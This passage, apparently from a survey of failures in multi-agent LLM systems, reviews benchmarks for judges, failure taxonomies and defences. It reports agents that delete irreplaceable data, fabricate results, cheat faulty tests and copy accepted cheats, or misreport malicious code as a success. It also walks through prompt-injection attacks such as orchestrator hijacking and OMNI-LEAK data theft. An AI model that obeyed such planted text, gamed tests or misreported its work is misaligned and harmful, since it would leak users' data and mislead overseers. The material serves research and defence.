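Mistakes also tended to follow one another. In software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Yet 84.1% of failed runs in these two groups ended on a step that was correct on its own, so a reader who checks only the end of the record would usually see nothing wrong.

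Recovery depended heavily on the type of task. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages pointed them to the fault. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% therefore mostly reflects the large number of terminal tasks in the sample. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery and detection directional because they rest on smaller samples. Language models also judged whether an agent had noticed its mistake. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, so these rates don't cover them.

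Agents did serious harm in some runs that were scored as solved. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment and weeks of computation. In another, an agent made up a result instead of computing it. The audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The count is approximate because the two language models that reviewed the suspicious actions disagreed more on this question than on any other. A search for the step that caused a failure would also have missed the deletion, because the run was scored as solved.

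### How well judges find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark, TRAVERSE, and tested six judges on it. The table shows how often each judge found the first mistake in a failed run.

| Judge | Software, exact step | Software, within three steps | Computer use, exact step | Computer use, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
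| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

On the science runs, which average only ten steps, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tests the newer judges GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 270 failed runs that include images. The figures in the table may therefore understate what current models can do.

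A judge can locate a mistake only after flagging the run as containing one. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 31.7% of the failed software runs, which accounts for much of its low score. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of them, but about two in five of the software runs it flagged were correct.

F1 scores suggest that the judges were only slightly better at telling failed runs from correct ones than a judge that flagged every run. The best scores were 69.9 for software and 88.2 for computer use. Flagging every run would have scored about 68 and 86, because half of the software runs and three-quarters of the computer-use runs had failed. Rahman and colleagues describe deciding whether a run failed as much easier than finding the step where it went wrong, based on the best scores.

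These results don't necessarily conflict with those from OSWorld-Pro, where GPT-5.6-Sol came close to people at deciding whether a step completed a subgoal. That task is easier, because the judge receives a list of subgoals and can often see on the screen that one is complete. To find a first mistake, the judge has to work out what a good run would have looked like, what information the agent had at each point, and whether a doubtful choice could still have led to success. The scoring is also harsher, because an answer that is off by one step gets no credit.

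### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, which has 4 billion parameters. It first learned from 1,904 labelled runs. Gemini 3 Flash, which could see the correct labels, had written an explanation of every step in them. Scout then practised on the same runs through reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. For a failed run, R is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. The multiplication matters because most steps are correct. If R were the average of the two shares, Scout could earn 0.5 by approving every step, whereas the product gives it 0.

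Scout located the first mistake in 258 unseen runs more accurately than the much larger models in the comparison. It can also choose among several attempts at a task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 81.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in a single run. The success rate rose to 90.2% when Scout picked the most promising of five runs per task, and to 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro picked from the same runs.

The comparison with Gemini is fairer because five attempts cost more than one. Terminal tasks made up most of Scout's training data, and the gains on other tasks were smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench. Choosing a good run is a different skill from finding the faulty step in a bad one, so the 90.2% doesn't show how useful Scout would be to a developer trying to repair an agent.

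### What evaluators can detect before, during and after a run

All the methods described so far analyze a finished run. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also ask what an evaluator could have detected earlier. They scored 72 methods, from simple rules to language-model judges, on 1,187 system configurations and 1,162 recorded runs.

| When | Question | Best result | Simple comparison |
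|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Does the system have permissions it doesn't need? | F1 of 0.695 | 0.601 for flagging every permission |
| During | Will this run fail? | AUC of 0.818 (software), 0.645 (τ-bench) | About 0.5 for guessing |
| After | Did this run fail? | AUC of 0.850 (software), 0.665 (τ-bench) | About 0.5 for guessing |
| After | Which step was at fault? | 45.2% (Who&When) | 11.9% for guessing |

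In the refund shop, a check before the run could reveal that the records agent had permission to make payments, but not that the orchestrator would skip the eligibility check.

On the software runs, the best warning during a run was nearly as accurate as the best verdict afterwards, so an evaluator might be able to stop some failing runs early. On τ-bench, even the complete record gave only a weak signal. RecordRoute scored 37.46% on the same 126 runs that produced the 45.2% for finding the step, so it was not the best method available, although it beat every other method in its own comparison.

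Zhao and colleagues found a shortcut in their own data. In one of the six sources of configurations, the permission a task needed was always listed first. A rule that used only the order of the permissions, and not their names, found all 510 unnecessary permissions in that source with no false alarms. The perfect score came from how the researchers had built the data, and pooling the six sources would have hidden this.

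They had a similar problem with faults they planted in real runs. In one set, the edit left a mark that a simple check always detected, so they did not count results on planted faults as evidence about natural failures.

Run length can also mislead evaluators. On the software runs, Zhao and colleagues tested whether information about how steps depend on one another helps to detect failure. With a linear control for run size, adding this information raised the AUC by 0.147. When the control allowed a curved relationship between size and failure, adding it lowered the AUC by 0.005, so the dependency information had apparently been a proxy for size. On τ-bench, the gain was 0.046 with the linear control and 0.045 with the curved one.

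## Faults that arise between agents without an attacker

A run can fail even when every agent does its own part sensibly. In one case, Anthropic's lead agent sent vague instructions and two workers duplicated each other's research. A guide for organisations from Australia's Gradient Institute states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Recent experiments show how large the difference between individual and collective behaviour can be, and some of its causes.

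### Why individual results do not predict the group's

Suppose ten agents each send a request to one of two services, and each service can handle five requests. Every agent picks the first service half of the time. If five agents pick each service, all ten requests succeed. If all ten pick the same service, five requests fail. A test of any single agent would show that it picks the first service 50% of the time in both cases.

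*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows this effect in groups of nine agents. In one condition, all the agents in a group received the same number in their prompts. In the other, they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but groups whose agents received different numbers completed more requests.

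To show that working in a group causes a fault, an experiment should compare the same model working alone and in a group, on the same task and with the same token budget. The effect is the group's average score minus the lone agent's. The budget matters because groups usually use more tokens, so a better result may come from the extra computation. Instructions should also match, apart from those that create the group. Anthropic's comparison of its research team with a single agent doesn't meet this standard because the team mixed two models and Anthropic did not match the token budgets.

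### The MAST taxonomy

The best-known catalogue of faults in groups of agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it from records of runs instead of starting with a fixed list of faults. Six expert annotators took part in the analysis, which covered seven multi-agent systems and more than 200 tasks. The researchers revised the definitions over several rounds of labelling and ended with 14 failure modes in three categories. The examples below are from the refund shop.

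| Category | Example | Share, first version | Share, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | The records agent keeps looking up the same order | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | The records agent reports that an order is ineligible, and the orchestrator ignores the report | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | The orchestrator reports a refund without checking that the payment went through | 21.3% | 23.5% |

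Both sets of percentages are in use. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the first. Both sets are shares of the failures annotators found, so they don't measure how likely a run is to fail.

Agreement between the human annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.88. Agreement between a language model's labels and the experts' was 0.77, and agreement was 0.79 on systems that weren't used to build the taxonomy.

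Cemri and colleagues also found failure modes in successful runs, so identifying a fault in a failed run does not establish that it caused the failure. MAST also does not show that working in a group caused the faults, since that would require a comparison with lone agents. Many of the faults also occur in single agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST to agents that work alone and kept or reinterpreted most of its categories. For instance, an agent that ignores another agent's message resembles one that ignores its own earlier observation.

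### What later studies confirmed and revised

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared MAST with 1,196 failures reported on GitHub. All 14 MAST modes matched at least one type in the paper's own taxonomy, but 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The GitHub failures mostly involved carrying out actions, using tools and running infrastructure, while MAST was more detailed on coordination between agents. A developer who uses only MAST could therefore look for a misunderstanding between agents when the actual cause is a change in an outside service's interface.

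Later annotators have also agreed less than MAST's did. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people classified 536 multi-agent failures with a different, four-category scheme. Their agreement on the exact set of categories was 0.574, measured with a version of kappa for three or more annotators. They disagreed most about whether an agent was stuck or repeating itself. The schemes and runs were different, so this doesn't contradict MAST's 0.88, but it suggests that a new team should measure its own agreement before relying on such labels.

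*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which used MAST on newer benchmarks, also warns that some failure modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a system whose agents rarely exchange messages may show fewer of these failures without coordinating any better.

MAST's systems also had a single owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents served different people or organisations and held private information, and found 20 failure modes. No agent in any run went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. One agent preparing a legal document reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent had the report and nobody had asked for it. Scores for the final result often did not reveal such faults, so the paper recommends scoring each agent on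 how well it serves the interests of whoever it represents.

### When no agent takes responsibility for safety

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents (a project manager and eight programmers). Every agent in a comparison used the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models and usually ran each setup about 30 times.

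One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

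The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. The team scored about 59 points lower than the lone agent with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's result on one team task therefore doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

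Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. An agent programming one module might never test the whole program, or might see the program miss sick patients and decide that another module was at fault. A language model read the records and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it.

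Pooled over the five models, the lone agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24.1 points. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced it to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, the behaviours accounted for only 16%.

Even the 84% does not prove the cause. The researchers randomly assigned runs to teams or lone agents but did not assign the three behaviours, so some other difference between runs could explain both the testing and the safer program. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every positive label with a quotation from the record.

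The team's remedies give more direct evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. The table shows how many points each setup gained over the ordinary team.

| Setup | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
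| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Before work began, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety.

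A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aimed to match the lone agent's balance of safety and cost. The combined remedy came close on most models, but Opus 4.6 still trailed by 8 points on the news task.

### How cheating spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a different group effect in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed in advance. The total of 20,111 agents counts an agent three times if it worked for three rounds. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

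When GPT-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The increase came from an extra sentence in the team instructions, not from working in a team. That sentence explained that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Vaid found that 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given the sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams did once he removed it from their instructions.

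Seeing another agent cheat made some models more likely to cheat. Among agents whose shared record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. These agents had not been randomly assigned to see a cheat, so a later experiment that set the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer estimate. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one, 96% did. The same change took GPT-5.6-terra from 17% to 58% and GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

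Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected work cheated too. The rejected code still showed them how to pass. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabelled, and 82% did when it had been accepted.

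Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Without warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used one model and began with a planted cheat, so they show how cheating can spread but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

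### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, which was a single agent serving all users, with teams that had one agent per user. The 77 scenarios covered four settings in which users competed for something limited: computing time, places in a software release, clinic appointments, or a group order or booking.

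| Setting and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. The teams in these comparisons could exchange messages. Without messages, performance collapsed on the computing jobs and group orders, but in the clinic the Opus 5 team did better without them than with them, by 81.0% to 69.5% on the runs that both teams completed. The clinic's agents could still share information through patient notes.

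The causes differed by setting. On the computing jobs, many agents in large teams never acted. Only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of 16, compared with 66% in teams of four. In group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but it had read the request before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. An evaluator who checked only whether the message was sent would miss this fault.

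### How well the comparisons isolate the group

| Study | Same model and task | Same budget | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Yes | No | The manager divides the work and passes on instructions |
| Vaid | Yes | Yes, up to 20 tool calls per agent | An extra sentence in the first comparison, which a later experiment isolated |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Yes | No | The coordinator sees every user's request in one place |

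Vaid's comparison is the cleanest, partly because each agent solved the whole problem separately. It measures how seeing other agents' work influences an agent, but does not test whether agents can divide a job.

The unequal budgets in the other two studies are a smaller problem than they seem. A full set of Opus 5 team runs in three of Paliskara and colleagues' settings used about 3.4 billion tokens, out of 5.4 billion for all the setups. The talking teams thus used more tokens than all the alternatives combined and still did worse. But neither study can separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of spreading information among them. That may not matter to a company choosing between two designs, since it would get both effects together.

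### Coordination designs that help

Groups of agents sometimes outperform a single agent. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 controlled experiments with five ways of organising agents. Results ranged from an 81% improvement over a single agent to a 70% drop, depending on the task. Cemri and colleagues raised success rates by redesigning existing systems, though failures remained.

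The remedies that worked in Paliskara and colleagues' study each addressed a specific fault. On the software releases, adding a lead who announced the order of priority and dropped the last item raised both models' teams to 97%, above the coordinator. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead if every agent knew the order. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator scored 84.3%, but without the new instructions, so the result is stronger evidence for the instructions than for the team.

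Appointing a lead to place group orders hardly helped. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, 47.4% honoured the request with a lead, compared with 45.5% with no change. A lead can settle who is responsible, but it can't act on a message it hasn't read. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%.

### Testing a group in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents in stages, from simulation to deployment, so that the possible harm increases gradually. They also advise comparing the group with a suitable baseline, red-teaming it, and studying records of its real behaviour. Their guide covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent, so it fits the refund shop better than agents negotiating for rival companies.

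The shop could begin with simulated customers and a payment tool that moves no money. It would run one agent and the full group on the same orders, including some ineligible for refunds, and see whether any agent checks eligibility before paying. It could also put a wrongly approved refund in the shared record to see whether other agents copy it. Next, the group could handle real requests while staff approve every payment. If the results remain good, the shop could let the agents pay small refunds themselves and keep checking the records for skipped steps.

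The later stages are necessary because a simulation covers only the situations its designers chose. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30% on one programming problem and zero on the next, so a team that had tested only the second would have concluded that its agents did not cheat.

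## Attacks on the orchestrator through content the system reads

The faults in the previous section arose by accident, but an attacker can cause similar ones without controlling any agent. The attacker only needs to place text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a customer's order note.

### The parts an attacker can reach

Two public catalogues cover attacks on agents. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, consulted more than 100 experts for its list of the ten most critical risks. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents a catalogue based on the company's red-teaming of its own agents and interviews with outside developers. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of tests on deployed systems. The table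 matches the two catalogues' categories to five parts of the orchestration layer, but only approximately, because the catalogues divide the subject differently.

| Part | What the system takes on trust | What an attacker gains | OWASP category | Microsoft category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and routing | The content and status reports that agents return | A new goal, or a different choice of the next agent | Agent Goal Hijack | Goal hijacking, flow manipulation |
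| Delegation messages | That a message comes from the agent it names and reflects the user's request | Influence over an agent the attacker cannot reach directly | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Impersonation |
| Tool descriptions and results | That a tool does what its description says and returns only data | Harmful use of legitimate tools | Tool Misuse, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Plugin abuse, supply chain compromise |
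| Shared memory | That stored information is true | Influence over later steps and later runs | Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory poisoning, session context contamination |
| Identities and permissions | Credentials and claimed roles that pass between agents | The rights of a more powerful agent or user | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Inter-agent trust escalation |

OWASP's other four risks mostly describe consequences, such as one false signal spreading through many agents.

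Several of these attacks have happened outside the laboratory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data. Copilot used the victim's permissions, and the victim did not have to click on anything. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack in which text planted in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini influenced its answers weeks later.

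In Microsoft's tests, text in outside content was the most reliable way into a system. Red teams often used it to plant instructions in an agent's memory, where a single success could affect many later sessions. Microsoft gives no counts, so it is hard to judge from these findings how often such attacks succeed.

Planted text alone is enough for the two attacks that researchers have measured most closely on orchestrated systems. Attackers who control an agent or a tool have more options.

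### How planted text changes which agent acts

An orchestrator decides what to do next partly from what its agents report. Their reports contain the data the user asked for, and also metadata, such as progress updates and error messages. The metadata is useful because it lets the orchestrator try another approach when one fails. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that outside content can imitate it. They call the attack control-flow hijacking, and in general terms it works as follows:

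1. A user makes a harmless request that requires an agent to read something from outside.
2. The agent reads the malicious content and passes it on as if it were an ordinary report on the task.
3. The orchestrator changes its plan and calls an agent with more authority, such as one that can run programs.
4. That agent does what the attacker wanted.

If an agent reads an attacker's content at step t of a trajectory, the steps up to and including t look like those of any normal run, and the attacker influences everything after that. Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its own authority for them.

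In the refund shop, a customer's note could lead the records agent to report that an order needs no further checks, and the orchestrator would then go straight to the payments agent.

### Success rates in three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They tried three of AutoGen's several kinds of orchestrator. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now old.

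The attacker tried to make the system run a malicious program. The researchers altered the code-executing agent to write a unique mark to a file instead, and they counted an attack as successful if the mark appeared. The table shows results for an attack that began with a web page. Each figure for a model comes from 60 runs.

| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections | Direct request |
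|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% across models, but the figures in the table average between 49% and 77%. The averages reported for AutoGen match the paper's per-model results for a different attack, delivered through a file on the user's computer, so the researchers seem to have swapped two sets of numbers. The attack was highly successful by either set of averages.

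The last two columns are for comparison. Three older prompt injection designs almost never worked on the same systems. Direct requests to run malicious code worked mainly on the Gemini models, which accounted for 61 of the 67 successes.

Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking works even when the individual agents resist prompt injection. Their comparisons with older injections support this only indirectly, because they also tested whole systems rather than single agents. The older injections may have failed because the models had learned to recognise them. Better evidence comes from GPT-4o, which never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly but did so in 58% to 90% of runs when the request arrived through a web page.

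The Round Robin results are the most surprising because the agents take turns in a fixed order, so the attacker couldn't change which agent came next. The attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. The fixed order included an agent that could run programs, so the attacker only had to influence what that agent did on its turn.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised a program as malicious and wrote warnings in the code, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded, so the orchestrator ordered it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the system finished a harmless task, then explored the folder unprompted and ran a malicious file that nobody had mentioned.

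*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) also finds that planted content can reach the orchestrator. Attacks that manipulated the orchestrator of a six-agent system succeeded 28% of the time, slightly less often than attacks on messages between agents (31%), but each success did more damage because it spread to the whole system.

### How OMNI-LEAK gets past access control

In OMNI-LEAK, the system with a database agent and an email agent, an attacker who directly asks for employees' social security numbers gets nothing. Access control prevents the database agent from seeing that the private table even exists.

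The attack by Naik and colleagues uses another person's access rights. The planted text sits in a public table. Later, an employee with access to the private data asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the planted text while operating with that employee's rights and retrieves the private numbers. Its report then leads the orchestrator to have the email agent (which the paper calls the notification agent) send the numbers to the attacker.

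Every access check in this run returns the correct result, since the employee is allowed to see the numbers. But the checks do not determine whether the employee wanted the numbers or where the numbers will go next.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version for an attacker who knows the database's layout and another for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, which makes 3,000 runs per model. They report the expected number of user queries per successful theft:

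expected queries = all runs / successful runs, rounded up

A result of 20 therefore means a success rate of about 5%. The next table shows results on the medium-sized database for an attacker who doesn't know the layout. The attacker's goal differs between the columns, because a system without an email agent cannot send email. In the first two systems, the goal was to copy the private data into the public table.

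| Model | Database agent alone (copy) | With an orchestrator (copy) | With an email agent too (email) | With two more agents (email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | No success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | 450 | No success | No success |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |

The first two columns compare an agent on its own with the same agent under an orchestrator, a comparison Triedman and colleagues did not make. Adding the orchestrator made GPT-4.1 about five times as likely to leak the data but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to do so. The GPT-4.1 result is uncertain, because one success in 250 queries probably means only two successes in 500 runs. The pattern was similar on the other two databases, though, with GPT-4.1's leak rate rising about fourfold on one and two-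 to threefold on the other.

In the last two columns, Naik and colleagues added a scheduling agent and a report-writing agent that the attack did not need. The GPT models' leak rates changed little, while Gemini's fell by half. So a larger system isn't always easier to attack, and a test of one agent is a poor guide to the whole system because it can overstate or understate the risk.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt to make it email the data. Naik and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training to recognise suspicious email addresses. But when the goal was to copy the data and the attacker knew the layout, the database agent alone leaked it about once in every 10 to 15 queries. A red team that tested only email theft would have considered the model safe.

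They also conclude that hiding the database's layout gives little protection. This holds for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-4.1 leaked data about two to three times as often when the attacker knew the layout. Microsoft's red team similarly found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on first learning how a system worked, often just by asking the system.

### The limits of the OMNI-LEAK results

The results cover one simple design, models from 2025, and invented databases of 5, 20 and 100 employees. Database size had no clear effect on the attack's success, but even 100 records is very small for a company. Naik and colleagues placed the text in the database themselves, so the success rates apply only after an attacker has done the same.

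The attack is also easier to notice than its low success rate suggests. On the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered 92.0% of ordinary questions correctly without an attack and 64.8% during one. Wrong answers would therefore far outnumber successful thefts, and some users might report them.

An attack that rarely works can still matter if people use the system often. Naik and colleagues estimate that an attack that works once in 500 queries could leak data within five days at a company with 100 staff. This assumes that each person makes one query a day, has access to the private data, and reaches the planted text. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 500 is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

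### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Newer models do better on some tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo to orchestrated systems by dividing its tools among two to four agents. It tested each model on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
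|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |

The two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, almost always resisted. But the weakest model also had a low attack success rate, probably because it often failed at multi-step tasks, including the attacker's. Vulnerability may therefore rise with ability at first and fall only once a model can recognise an attack. Triedman and colleagues saw signs of this rise on CrewAI, where a system usually leaked data more often with GPT-4o as its orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini. They attributed this to GPT-4o being better at carrying out multi-step attacks.

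Results for recent models also vary widely with the attack and the task. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted content succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 58% to 59% of attempts on tasks such as preparing legal documents, and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 10% to 13%. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) reports that the attack success rate fell from 64% for Claude 4.5 to 32% for Claude 4.6, but was about the same for GPT-5.2 (61%) and GPT-5.4 (62%).

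Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero result doesn't mean it is immune. Their attacks came from an existing benchmark, whereas people who adapted their attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. Even at a 1.5% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

A strong orchestrator can't make up for a weak agent below it, either. Naik and colleagues combined Claude Sonnet 4, their most robust model, with GPT-4.1-mini, their most vulnerable. With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini below it, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction so that it no longer looked suspicious, and Sonnet 4 saw only the paraphrase. With the roles reversed, attacks succeeded at most once in 84 queries, and usually never.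 If the refund shop can afford only one strong model, this result favours using it for the records agent, which reads what customers write.

### Fixing the permitted sequence in advance

Defences that filter or label outside text depend on what a model has learned, so they cannot guarantee that an attack will fail. An alternative is to decide which agents may act, and in what order, before the system reads anything from outside.

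*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues proposed in 2025, works in two stages. During planning, a language model draws a graph of the permitted calls between agents and writes conditions for each one. During the run, a program blocks any call missing from the graph, and a judge then checks the remaining calls against their conditions.

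For the shop, the graph would lead from the look-up to the eligibility check, then to the customer's confirmation, and finally to the payment. A customer's note could not add a shortcut from the look-up to the payment. The conditions also matter, since the Round Robin results show that a fixed order isn't enough if a powerful agent gets a turn anyway. One condition might be that the payment must not exceed the price on the order.

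The graph check is reliable because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but building the graph does. If the planning model permits too much, the excess permissions remain for the whole task. The second check also relies on a judge, and Brown and colleagues found that a single false sentence can overturn a judge's correct verdict.

### Keeping instructions and data apart between agents

CaMeL, a stricter 2025 defence for single agents, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program that lists the tool calls. The other, which has no tools, processes the outside text. Planted text can change a value in the program, such as a summary, but it cannot add a call. An agent like this has control-flow integrity, meaning it stays within a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

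Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system can let untrusted text influence its plans even if each of its agents, on its own, prevents this. Suppose an agent reads untrusted data and can call a second agent. Some user requests will require it to include the data in its message to the second agent. The second agent treats that message as a trusted instruction and plans accordingly. If the agent that reads the data is at the bottom of the hierarchy, the agent above it can receive the data and send it back in a new instruction. Either way, the untrusted data influences a plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with three agents that all used CaMeL.

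Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. A program refuses to send any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the shop, the orchestrator could tell the payments agent to refund the order identified in the data, but it could not copy a customer's note into the instruction.

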